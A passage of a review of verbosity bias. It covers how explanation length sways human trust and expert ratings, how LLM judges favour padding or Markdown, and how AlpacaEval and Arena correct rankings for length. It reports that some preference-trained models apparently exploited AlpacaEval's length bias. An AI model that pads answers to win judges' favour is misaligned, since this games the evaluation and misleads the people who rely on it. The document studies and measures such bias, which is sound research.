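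Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether the length of a language model's explanation affects how much people trust its answer. In three experiments, a total of 179 participants saw questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

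The explanations came in three lengths. For the long version, the researchers gave the model no instruction about length, and the median explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. For the short version, they told the model to use as few words as possible, which reduced the median to between 24 and 34 words. The third version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median of nine words. Each question appeared about equally often at each length, so the long explanations were not paired with easier questions.

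Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence was highest after long explanations, lower after short ones, and lowest after a bare statement. They plot average confidence for each type of explanation but do not state how many percentage points length added. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if the two differed in their effect on confidence than if they did not. For short explanations against bare statements, it was over 100.

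The extra confidence did not come with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favoured no true difference. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained information about which answers were right that the explanations did not convey.

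The participants had little besides the explanation to judge by. Steyvers and colleagues picked many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, people followed the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model. An expert could have checked the reasoning and might have benefited from a longer explanation.

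The long explanations contained reasons that the short ones left out, so they were not strictly padding, and a reader may sensibly trust an answer more after seeing reasons that hold together. Shortening could also damage an explanation. In one published example, GPT-3.5 had to express doubt about answer A in as few words as possible, and it ended by declaring that the correct answer was D. A reader who lost confidence after seeing this was not responding to length. The experiments show that longer explanations can raise trust without helping people judge the answers, but they do not isolate the effect of words that add nothing.

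*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied more on an answer that came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. One participant said an answer without an explanation was "too hard to trust". The longer answers also differed from the shorter ones in content, so these effects can't be attributed to length alone.

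Errors may be easiest to spot in answers of medium length, but the evidence is thin. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers contained a planted error in the conclusion. Using a model fitted to the results, they estimated that people caught the error 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. However, the answers ran only from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues sorted them into length groups afterwards instead of writing each answer at several lengths. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, one or two unusually easy errors could produce the whole pattern.

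### Lawyers comparing legal documents

Verbosity bias is harder to test for in legal work, because a longer document may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess documents for 30 legal tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written each document under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The instructions concerned qualities such as depth of analysis and precision, but they also affected length. The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of pairs the document meant to be better was also longer.

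When the lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. To see how much of this depended on length, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version of the weaker one would have about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 such pairs.

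The excellent document had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and won 43.7% afterwards. Yang and colleagues split the result into a part *Q* due to other differences between the documents and a part *L* that goes with length. They assume that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, which gives

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437.

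Solving the two equations gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. At equal length, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time. Roughly two thirds of its original advantage over a 50% win rate was therefore associated with length, although the confidence interval for that share runs from about 44% to 94%.

This is strong evidence that experts prefer longer documents, but it does not measure verbosity bias. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may well fill some of them with useful analysis. The longer versions might have deserved some of their wins, and Yang and colleagues state that their design cannot separate the two possibilities. The result would be easier to interpret if a senior lawyer removed any useful additions from the longer versions or confirmed that they contained nothing new.

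The lawyers' speed suggests that they did not weigh every added sentence. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 460 words at 240 words a minute. In half of the original pairs, the two documents differed in length by more than that. Each lawyer saw the same three documents in three pairings, so the later comparisons needed less reading, but many of the documents were still too long to read closely in the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time by favouring longer documents.

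Which document was longer seemed to matter more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, the longer and supposedly better document won 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (over 960 words). Readers can see at a glance which document is longer, so this fits the idea that they use length as a cue, but a benefit from length that levels off would produce the same figures.

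Lawyers who instead scored documents one at a time against a detailed list of criteria gave the higher score to the better document in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Because the better document was nearly always the longer one, their scores also followed length much less closely. This was an improvement if the documents differed mainly in length, but if the excellent documents were much better, the criteria missed most of the difference in quality. The scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes per document.

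### When longer answers bring no benefit

A few studies find the opposite effect or none, but none of them isolates the effect of padding. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used conversations with an AI system in which some participants received answers tailored to their background. The tailoring made the answers 21 words longer on average. The average length of the answers a participant received did not predict how much the system persuaded them. Length varied as a by-product of other changes, so this is weak evidence against an effect. The differences in length were also modest compared with the doubling or tripling in the peer-review trial.

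*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. Students with harder problems may have received longer replies, so the figures do not establish that shortening the replies would help. They do suggest that a text's effect on understanding should be measured separately from its ratings.

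Readers' stated views on length can also differ from how they read. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a small comparison of two health chatbots, one that asked about users' circumstances and one that gave longer answers. Participants tended to say they valued long, comprehensive answers, even though they were more likely to scan them for the relevant parts. Six of the ten preferred the chatbot that asked questions, three preferred the one that gave longer answers, and one had no preference. The questions may explain this result better than length does, so it does not show that readers chose shorter answers for their brevity.

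### From ratings to decisions

The peer-review trial remains the most direct evidence that padding can raise experts' ratings, but its design limits how far the result generalizes. All the evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and their scores had no consequences for them. People whose ratings have consequences might read more carefully, or less carefully if they have a lot to read.

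The trial also used only ten reports. The confidence interval for τ comes from resampling the evaluators, not the reports, so it shows how precisely the trial measured the effect on these ten. A different ten might give a noticeably different figure. Kornish and Jones instead tested whether the effect was consistent across 29 ideas, which supports a broader conclusion about ideas of that kind. The trial's original reports were also short, at roughly 200 to 300 words. Padding a 2,000-word report might not impress readers, and might annoy them.

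The researchers wrote the padding by hand, which let them control its content, but it may differ from padding in ordinary use. A language model may produce smoother padding, or introduce mistakes that a careful reader would penalise. Readers who now see a great deal of machine-written text may also be warier of wordiness than the evaluators of 2022 were, but new trials would be needed to test these possibilities.

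Finally, a higher rating does not always change a decision. Suppose a research funder discards every referee report that scores below 4. An average gain of 0.56 points would save many reports that would otherwise have scored between about 3.4 and 4, but it would make no difference to those well above or below 4. If the funder instead rewards only the top tenth, padding mostly helps reports that were already close to it, and these displace others that were just as good. The purchase ratings for padded product ideas suggest that people may also rate a text more highly without being any readier to act on it.

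## Experiments with language-model judges

Padding raised the scores people gave in the peer-review trial, but tests of LLM judges give less consistent results. In 2023 tests, crude padding misled some judges almost every time but rarely misled GPT-4. Two 2026 audits report conflicting results for newer models, and both have problems that limit the conclusions their figures can support.

### Tests from 2023 and 2024

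Zheng and colleagues counted how often a judge preferred the answer with the doubled list to the original. According to Saito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. With 23 answers, that means at least 21 times for each of the weaker judges and at most two for GPT-4. But a repeated list is easy to spot, so GPT-4's resistance is weak evidence of how it would treat less obvious padding.

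For a less artificial test, Saito and colleagues compared the judges with people. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired conversations with an AI assistant in which a person had marked the more helpful one. They took the judge's error rate where people preferred the shorter text and subtracted its error rate where people preferred the longer one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 on this measure and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The people in the dataset also tended to choose longer answers. Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from similar human data, but they leave the cause open.

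Part of the gap could come from mistakes in the human labels, because the dataset has only one verdict per pair. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and people mislabel 30% of all pairs. They would mark the longer answer as better in 54 pairs, 12 of them wrongly, and the shorter one in 46 pairs, 18 of them wrongly. A perfect judge would disagree with 18 of those 46 labels and 12 of those 54, which gives it a verbosity score of 0.39 − 0.22 = +0.17 even though it has no bias. Several verdicts per pair would reduce this problem.

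On the multilingual material in *PARIKSHA*, people were slightly more likely than the LLM judges to choose the longer answer. This does not necessarily contradict Saito and colleagues, because the two studies used different texts, raters and measures. But it does mean that we can't assume LLM judges are more easily swayed by length than human raters.

The effect also varies with the task. In the experiment with 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, GPT-4's preference rose smoothly with length for a travel blog and an email to a professor, but its judgments of a blog post comparing smartphones were erratic when the lengths were close. Saito and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rated shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage. That preference was strong only when GPT-4 scored one summary at a time.

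### Padded pairs in five newer judges

Soumik tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded one to each of 50 questions covering mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178.

| Judge | Signed bias score on 50 padded pairs | Share of 25 truncated pairs in which it chose the complete text |
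|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Soumik gives no margins of error for the bias scores. With 50 pairs, a rough 95% interval extends about 0.25 to 0.28 on either side, or less if the judge declared many ties. So the scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly above zero, the score for Gemini Flash is borderline, and the other two are compatible with no preference. Soumik acknowledges that the pairs may mix the effect of length with the quality of the filler. For example, an expanded answer to a coding question could contain an explanation that some readers would want.

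#### How the finding changed between versions

These figures come from the June 2026 version. The April version, which scored verdicts by position instead of length, reported the opposite result, with all five judges preferring the shorter text (scores between −0.20 and −0.76).

This coding error is large enough to explain the reversal. In the 16 pairs where the longer text came second, the old coding counted a choice of the longer text as −1, and the new coding counts it as +1. Each such correction raises the average over 50 pairs by 0.04, so correcting all 16 pairs can raise a score by at most 0.64. The scores of Llama, Gemini Pro and Claude rose by exactly 0.64, and that of Gemini Flash by 0.60.

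The two versions together also make it possible to work out how the judges behaved in each group of pairs. Let *u* be the number of times a judge chose the longer text minus the number of times it chose the shorter one, among the 34 pairs where the longer text came first. Let *w* be the same difference among the other 16. Then

April score = (*u* − *w*) / 50 and June score = (*u* + *w*) / 50.

Solving for *u* and *w*, and dividing each by the number of pairs in its group, gives a separate bias score for each group.

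| Judge | April score | June score | Implied score, 34 pairs | Implied score, 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | +0.94 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | +1.00 |

The last two columns are approximate because the calculation assumes that the judges gave the same verdicts in both versions. Soumik probably reran at least part of the study, since some of his other results differ slightly between April and June.

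In 16 pairs, Gemini Flash's attempt to expand an answer came out shorter than the original. These attempts may have lost content or broken off early, so a judge could have good reason other than length to choose the original. Soumik kept these pairs in the score, where they account for 16 of Llama's 22 net choices in favour of the longer text and 16 of Gemini Pro's 20.

In the 34 pairs where the expansion worked, no judge clearly preferred the padded text. The values for Llama and Gemini Pro are positive, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about ±0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred the shorter text. If the reconstruction is right, the corrected figures are much weaker evidence of verbosity bias than they seem. Soumik has released his data, so other researchers could read the 16 failed expansions and score the two groups separately.

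The June version also contradicts itself. Its corrected table shows three judges leaning towards longer text, but one of the four main claims at the start of its results still describes a preference for conciseness. The old claim may be right for Claude, but not for all five judges as stated.

### Correlations near zero in 21 judges

In a much larger audit, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. To test for verbosity bias, they used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts. They calculated the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. A correlation of +1 would mean that the verdict followed length perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

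The 21 correlations ranged from 0.0004, for MiniMax M2.7, to 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models.

This audit includes all five of Soumik's judges, but the two sets of results are quite different. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the highest score on Soumik's padded pairs, has a correlation of only 0.0011. This is slightly lower than the 0.0035 for Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest score on those pairs.

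#### Why a raw correlation is not a padding test

The answers in MT-Bench come from different chatbots, so they differ in quality as well as length. Suppose that the better answer is also the longer one in 60% of pairs, and that all pairs differ by the same number of words. A judge that always chose the better answer would choose the longer one 60% of the time, and its verdicts would have a correlation of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 with length. A judge with a correlation of zero on the same pairs would have to reject some longer answers that were better.

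The correlation between length and a judge's preferences should be zero only if length and quality are unrelated in the pairs, as they should be in a padding test. With ordinary answers, a correlation near zero could mean that the judge ignores length and quality does not depend on it, or that the judge penalizes length even though longer answers are better.

The judges' agreement with people makes the result harder to explain. On pairs that people did not rate as ties, each of the 21 judges agreed with the human verdict between 79% and 85% of the time. If the experts' choices favoured longer answers even moderately, judges that agreed with them this often should have shown much of the same tendency. To show no overall preference for length, each judge would have had to favour the shorter answer when it disagreed with the experts, by just enough to cancel that tendency.

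#### Smaller than chance would produce

The correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. Even if length had no effect, chance would scatter them with a standard deviation of about 1/√2391 = 0.02, or about 0.015 if the two orders of each pair counted as independent judgments. Roughly half of the correlations should then be further from zero than 0.011, but none is. The judges assessed the same pairs and often agreed, which makes the clustering less surprising, but their disagreements should still have spread the values more widely.

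One possible explanation is how Norman and colleagues combined the two orders. They showed each pair of answers to the judge twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose one answer has 600 words, the other has 400, and the judge chooses the 600-word answer both times.

| Order | Length of A minus length of B | Verdict (A = +1, B = −1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer first | +200 | +1 | +200 |
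| Long answer second | −200 | −1 | +200 |
| Long answer second, with the length difference left unswapped | +200 | −1 | −200 |

The first two rows show the correct coding, and both products count towards a positive correlation. If the analysis reverses only the verdict, as in the last row, or only the length difference, the two products cancel. Every judge that gives consistent verdicts would then have a correlation near zero, whether it always chose the longer answer, always chose the shorter one or ignored length.

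With such an error, only the pairs where the verdict changed with the order would contribute to the correlations. Norman and colleagues report the rate of such changes for 17 judges, and it averages about a tenth of the MT-Bench pairs. The correlations would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √(0.1/2391) = 0.006. The reported values have a typical size of 0.004, which fits this explanation better than correctly coded data.

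This is suspicious but does not prove an error, since a correct analysis could have given the same values. The method description leaves out how the swapped verdicts were coded. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict and the code, which would quickly settle the question.

They also acknowledge that they used a single pairwise prompt, one measure of length, and only English text, and that they switched off or restricted extended reasoning in models capable of it. They say they are not claiming that verbosity bias is solved, but they recommend that people who validate judges stop giving it prominence under standard pairwise prompts. That advice is premature until someone checks the coding and repeats the audit with padded texts.

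### A larger preference for formatting

Soumik found a stronger preference for Markdown formatting than for length in most of his judges. The table shows each judge's two scores and its choices on the 30 pairs that he also showed to people.

| Judge | Padded pairs | Markdown against plain prose | Markdown chosen, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
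| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Human annotators | not tested | not tested | 57% |

The scores for formatting are more reliable than those for padding, because Soumik balanced the order of the texts and kept their content fixed in the formatting tests. The two effects need separate tests, since Claude Sonnet 4 tended to choose the shorter of two texts but preferred Markdown almost as strongly as the Gemini models did.

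The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version every time for mathematics and strongly preferred it for coding and factual questions. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and Gemini Pro's score fell to +0.25. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45) and, slightly, for coding (−0.15).

Some of this preference for Markdown may be good judgment, since a numbered derivation is easier to follow than the same steps in a paragraph. Soumik checked this against human annotators, who chose Markdown much less often than four of the five judges did. But the check was small. One of the two annotators was Soumik himself, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. He excluded a third volunteer, who had chosen the first text every time. The gap between people and the Gemini models is probably too large to be chance, but the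 comparison with Llama is less certain.

Soumik recommends giving texts the same formatting before an LLM judges them. This is easier than equalising their length, because a program can remove headings and bold type without deciding which words are useful. But standardising the formatting would also remove any real benefit a table or list gave the reader.

### Prompts and reasoning as remedies

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to use the simplest proposed remedy, which is to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length and focus on the quality of the information. This could overcorrect a judge like Claude Sonnet 4, which already seems to penalise padding. It could also lead a judge to treat a necessary qualification as padding.

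The guide also suggests cutting all answers to a fixed length before judging them. Writers then gain nothing by adding text beyond the cut-off. But this also removes useful content from the end of long answers and favours writers who put their main points first. Padding at the start would still reach the judge and would push useful content past the cut-off.

#### Step-by-step prompts

Soumik tested more elaborate prompts. One asked the judge to analyse both answers step by step before giving a verdict. Another combined this analysis with a rubric (a list of criteria that the judge scores one by one) and swapped the order of the answers.

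| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Both prompts moved verdicts towards the longer text in every judge except Gemini Pro. Many of the changes are small, and Llama's change from +0.44 to +0.46 could come from a single pair on which it switched from a tie to the longer text. GPT-4o changed most, from roughly no preference to a moderate preference for length. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

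The rubric, which covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, could contribute to this. A judge can easily give a longer answer more credit for completeness and depth, and no criterion directly rewards brevity. Adding one would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The same arithmetic suggests that the 16 pairs with failed expansions account for more than half of GPT-4o's shift under the step-by-step prompt. If the shorter texts in those pairs were defective, the prompt may have helped GPT-4o detect the defects, and its higher score would partly reflect better judgment.

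The April version presented some of these changes as improvements. There, the combined prompt moved Llama's score from −0.20 to −0.02, apparently removing almost all of the bias. With the corrected coding, the same prompt moves the score from +0.44 to +0.56. Anyone who chose a prompt based on the earlier figures may have made the judge more responsive to length.

Yet the combined prompt made some judges agree more with people. On a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, agreement rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but Soumik found no clear improvement for GPT-4o or Gemini Pro. A prompt can therefore improve overall agreement while strengthening the preference for length. The two effects may be connected if the people who gave the verdicts also tended to prefer longer answers.

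Part of the gain may come from fewer ties. Claude declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench pairs with the plain prompt and in 12% with the combined prompt. A judge that declares fewer ties also has more opportunities to show a preference on padded pairs, where a tie is the intended verdict.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without a special prompt. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models from Alibaba with this reasoning turned on and off. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. To test for verbosity bias, they used only tasks with verifiable answers and had another language model make the worse answer wordier.

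Jayarao and colleagues build their method on CALM, a framework that Ye, Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. CALM alters the material in ways that should not affect the verdict and checks how often the verdict stays the same. Jayarao and colleagues report this consistency for their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Change to the material | Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
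|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer made wordier | Difficult chat | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| Worse answer made wordier | Reasoning problems | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Difficult chat | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Reasoning problems | 84.4% | 96.6% |

On difficult chat questions, making a wrong answer wordier disturbed the judges' verdicts far more than adding an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. This was not the case on reasoning problems, perhaps because a judge that can check the solution needs other cues less. The comparison is rough because the test of wordier answers used a narrower set of tasks.

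With reasoning on, average consistency under padding rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the judge ignore superficial features such as length. Consistency alone does not establish that, because the measure does not show whether the changed verdicts moved towards the padded answer. A judge whose verdicts varied for other reasons would score poorly even if length had no effect on them.

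It is also unclear what the percentages measure, since the paper describes them as consistency in one place and accuracy in another. If they measure accuracy, they need to be compared with the judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs. On difficult chat, the judge scored 60.1% on ordinary pairs and 59.5% on padded ones with reasoning off, and 78.8% and 71.9% with reasoning on. On this reading, reasoning made the judge more accurate on both kinds of pair, but padding reduced its accuracy more when reasoning was on. The narrower selection of tasks could also explain the difference, so the study cannot show that reasoning protects against padding in particular.

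It also tested for bias in only one small model. The results give a reason to repeat the audit by Norman and colleagues with reasoning switched on, since many of its 21 judges would normally use reasoning.

### Which judges and tasks still show the bias

Verbosity bias is clearest in the oldest judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which preferred repeated lists almost every time. Better content cannot explain this preference. Among newer judges, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most likely to reward padding, but the evidence is weak when the failed expansions are excluded. Claude Sonnet 4 probably penalises padding. For the newer models in the audit by Norman and colleagues, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the reported correlations do not show whether the models have a verbosity bias.

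The effect of verbosity bias may depend as much on the task as on the model. *AudioJudge* found that judges of speech favoured the longer answer in pairs that people had rated as ties, but that this did not change the ranking of the systems. A weak preference for length can decide a close comparison without outweighing a clear difference in quality, and it changes a ranking only when closely matched systems differ consistently in length. An LLM that ranks systems reliably can therefore still be swayed by length when someone asks it to choose between two texts of similar merit.

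*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for language models that review scientific papers, found that longer manuscripts received higher scores. This preference for length need not be verbosity bias, because longer manuscripts may contain more experiments or fuller proofs. Padding a set of manuscripts, as Goldberg and colleagues did with referee reports, would be a better test.

Such a test would need to be much larger than Soumik's. With 50 pairs, a study can reliably detect only a signed bias score of about 0.4 or more. Detecting a score of 0.1 with 80% probability would take nearly 800 pairs if the judge declared no ties, or about 400 if it declared a tie in half of them. Without ties, a score of 0.1 means the padded text wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%. A bias this small would hardly be noticeable in a single verdict, but it could add up when one model judges thousands of texts.

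## Leaderboards and their corrections for length

Small biases can add up on public leaderboards, which combine thousands of pairwise comparisons into one ranking of language models. An LLM judge makes the comparisons on AlpacaEval, while members of the public make them on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). Longer answers tended to win more often on both leaderboards, and each has published rankings that correct for length.

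### From comparisons to rankings

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline, currently GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline has a win rate of 50% by definition.

Arena has no fixed opponent. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible do not count. A raw win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet, so Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each model a strength β and assumes that

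P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B), where logistic(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*).

The fitted strengths are those that best predict the votes. Arena reports them on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

The designers of AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because in the data they analysed, people's preference for longer answers was similar to the judge's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this became a problem once developers treated AlpacaEval as a leaderboard, because models could then exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

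### AlpacaEval's length control

Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model *m*, the baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((ℓ_m − ℓ_b) / *s*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ].

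The first term is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.

The second term is the effect of length, where ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens out below 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ, which the regression estimates separately for each model, measures how closely the verdicts on that model's answers followed their length.

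The third term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much the comparison depends on that difficulty. The term explains some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise, but it does not correct for bias.

If the two answers are equally long, ℓ_m − ℓ_b is zero and the length term disappears. The corrected win rate is therefore

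100 × the average over all *x* of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ].

In an invented example with only two instructions, a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ = 0.8, *s* = 300 words and ψ_m − ψ_b = 1.

| Instruction | γ_x | Extra words | Length term | Predicted win rate | Win rate with the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5 | 300 | 0.61 | 64.8% | 50.0% |
| Second | −0.5 | 600 | 0.77 | 44.3% | 26.9% |
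| Average | | | | 54.5% | 38.4% |

For the first instruction, the terms add up to −0.5 + 0.61 + 0.5 = 0.61, and logistic(0.61) is 64.8%. Without the length term, they add up to zero, which gives 50%. The correction turns the model's apparent overall win over the baseline into a clear loss. The second answer has twice as many extra words as the first, but its length term is only about a quarter larger.

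Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients one model at a time, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. Like an ordinary win rate, the corrected figure is 50% for the baseline against itself, and a score of 30% becomes 70% when the two models are swapped.

The method works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter. If every answer were longer by a large and similar amount, the length term would be almost the same for all instructions, and the regression could hardly separate the effect of length from the model's general strength.

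### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could change its score by telling six models either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to "answer with as much detail as possible". The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model | Original: verbose | Original: standard | Original: concise | Corrected: verbose | Corrected: standard | Corrected: concise |
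|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's original score by 41 percentage points. After the correction for length, the range was about 10 points. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts fell from about 25% of the average score to 10%.

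This relative measure makes the improvement look more even than it was. In percentage points, the range fell from 10.9 to 0.7 for Mixtral, but only from 13.8 to 12.2 for the older GPT-4, and it rose slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 5.4 to 6.2. The correction raised these models' scores, so a difference of the same size became a smaller share of the total. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a brief answer can leave out something the reader needs.

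The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the one based on human votes on Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues found that the Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards. The improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

Models with short answers gained the most. The older GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and climbed five. Snorkel AI's fine-tuned version of Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

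The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preference judgments. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that such models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. Their developers may not have intended this, since training on preference judgments can lengthen answers even when nobody is trying to raise a leaderboard score.

Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The first averages two win rates, one on instructions where the model's answer is longer and one on those where it is shorter. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. These raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.95 and 0.96, and each reduced the relative variation across prompts to 15%, so the benefit of correcting for length does not depend entirely on the particular regression.

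### Style control on Chatbot Arena

People's votes can favour long answers too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, at a time when the research group LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model, namely the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The model becomes

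P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄),

where each *z* is the difference in one feature and each γ is the weight that the fit gives it. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths β.

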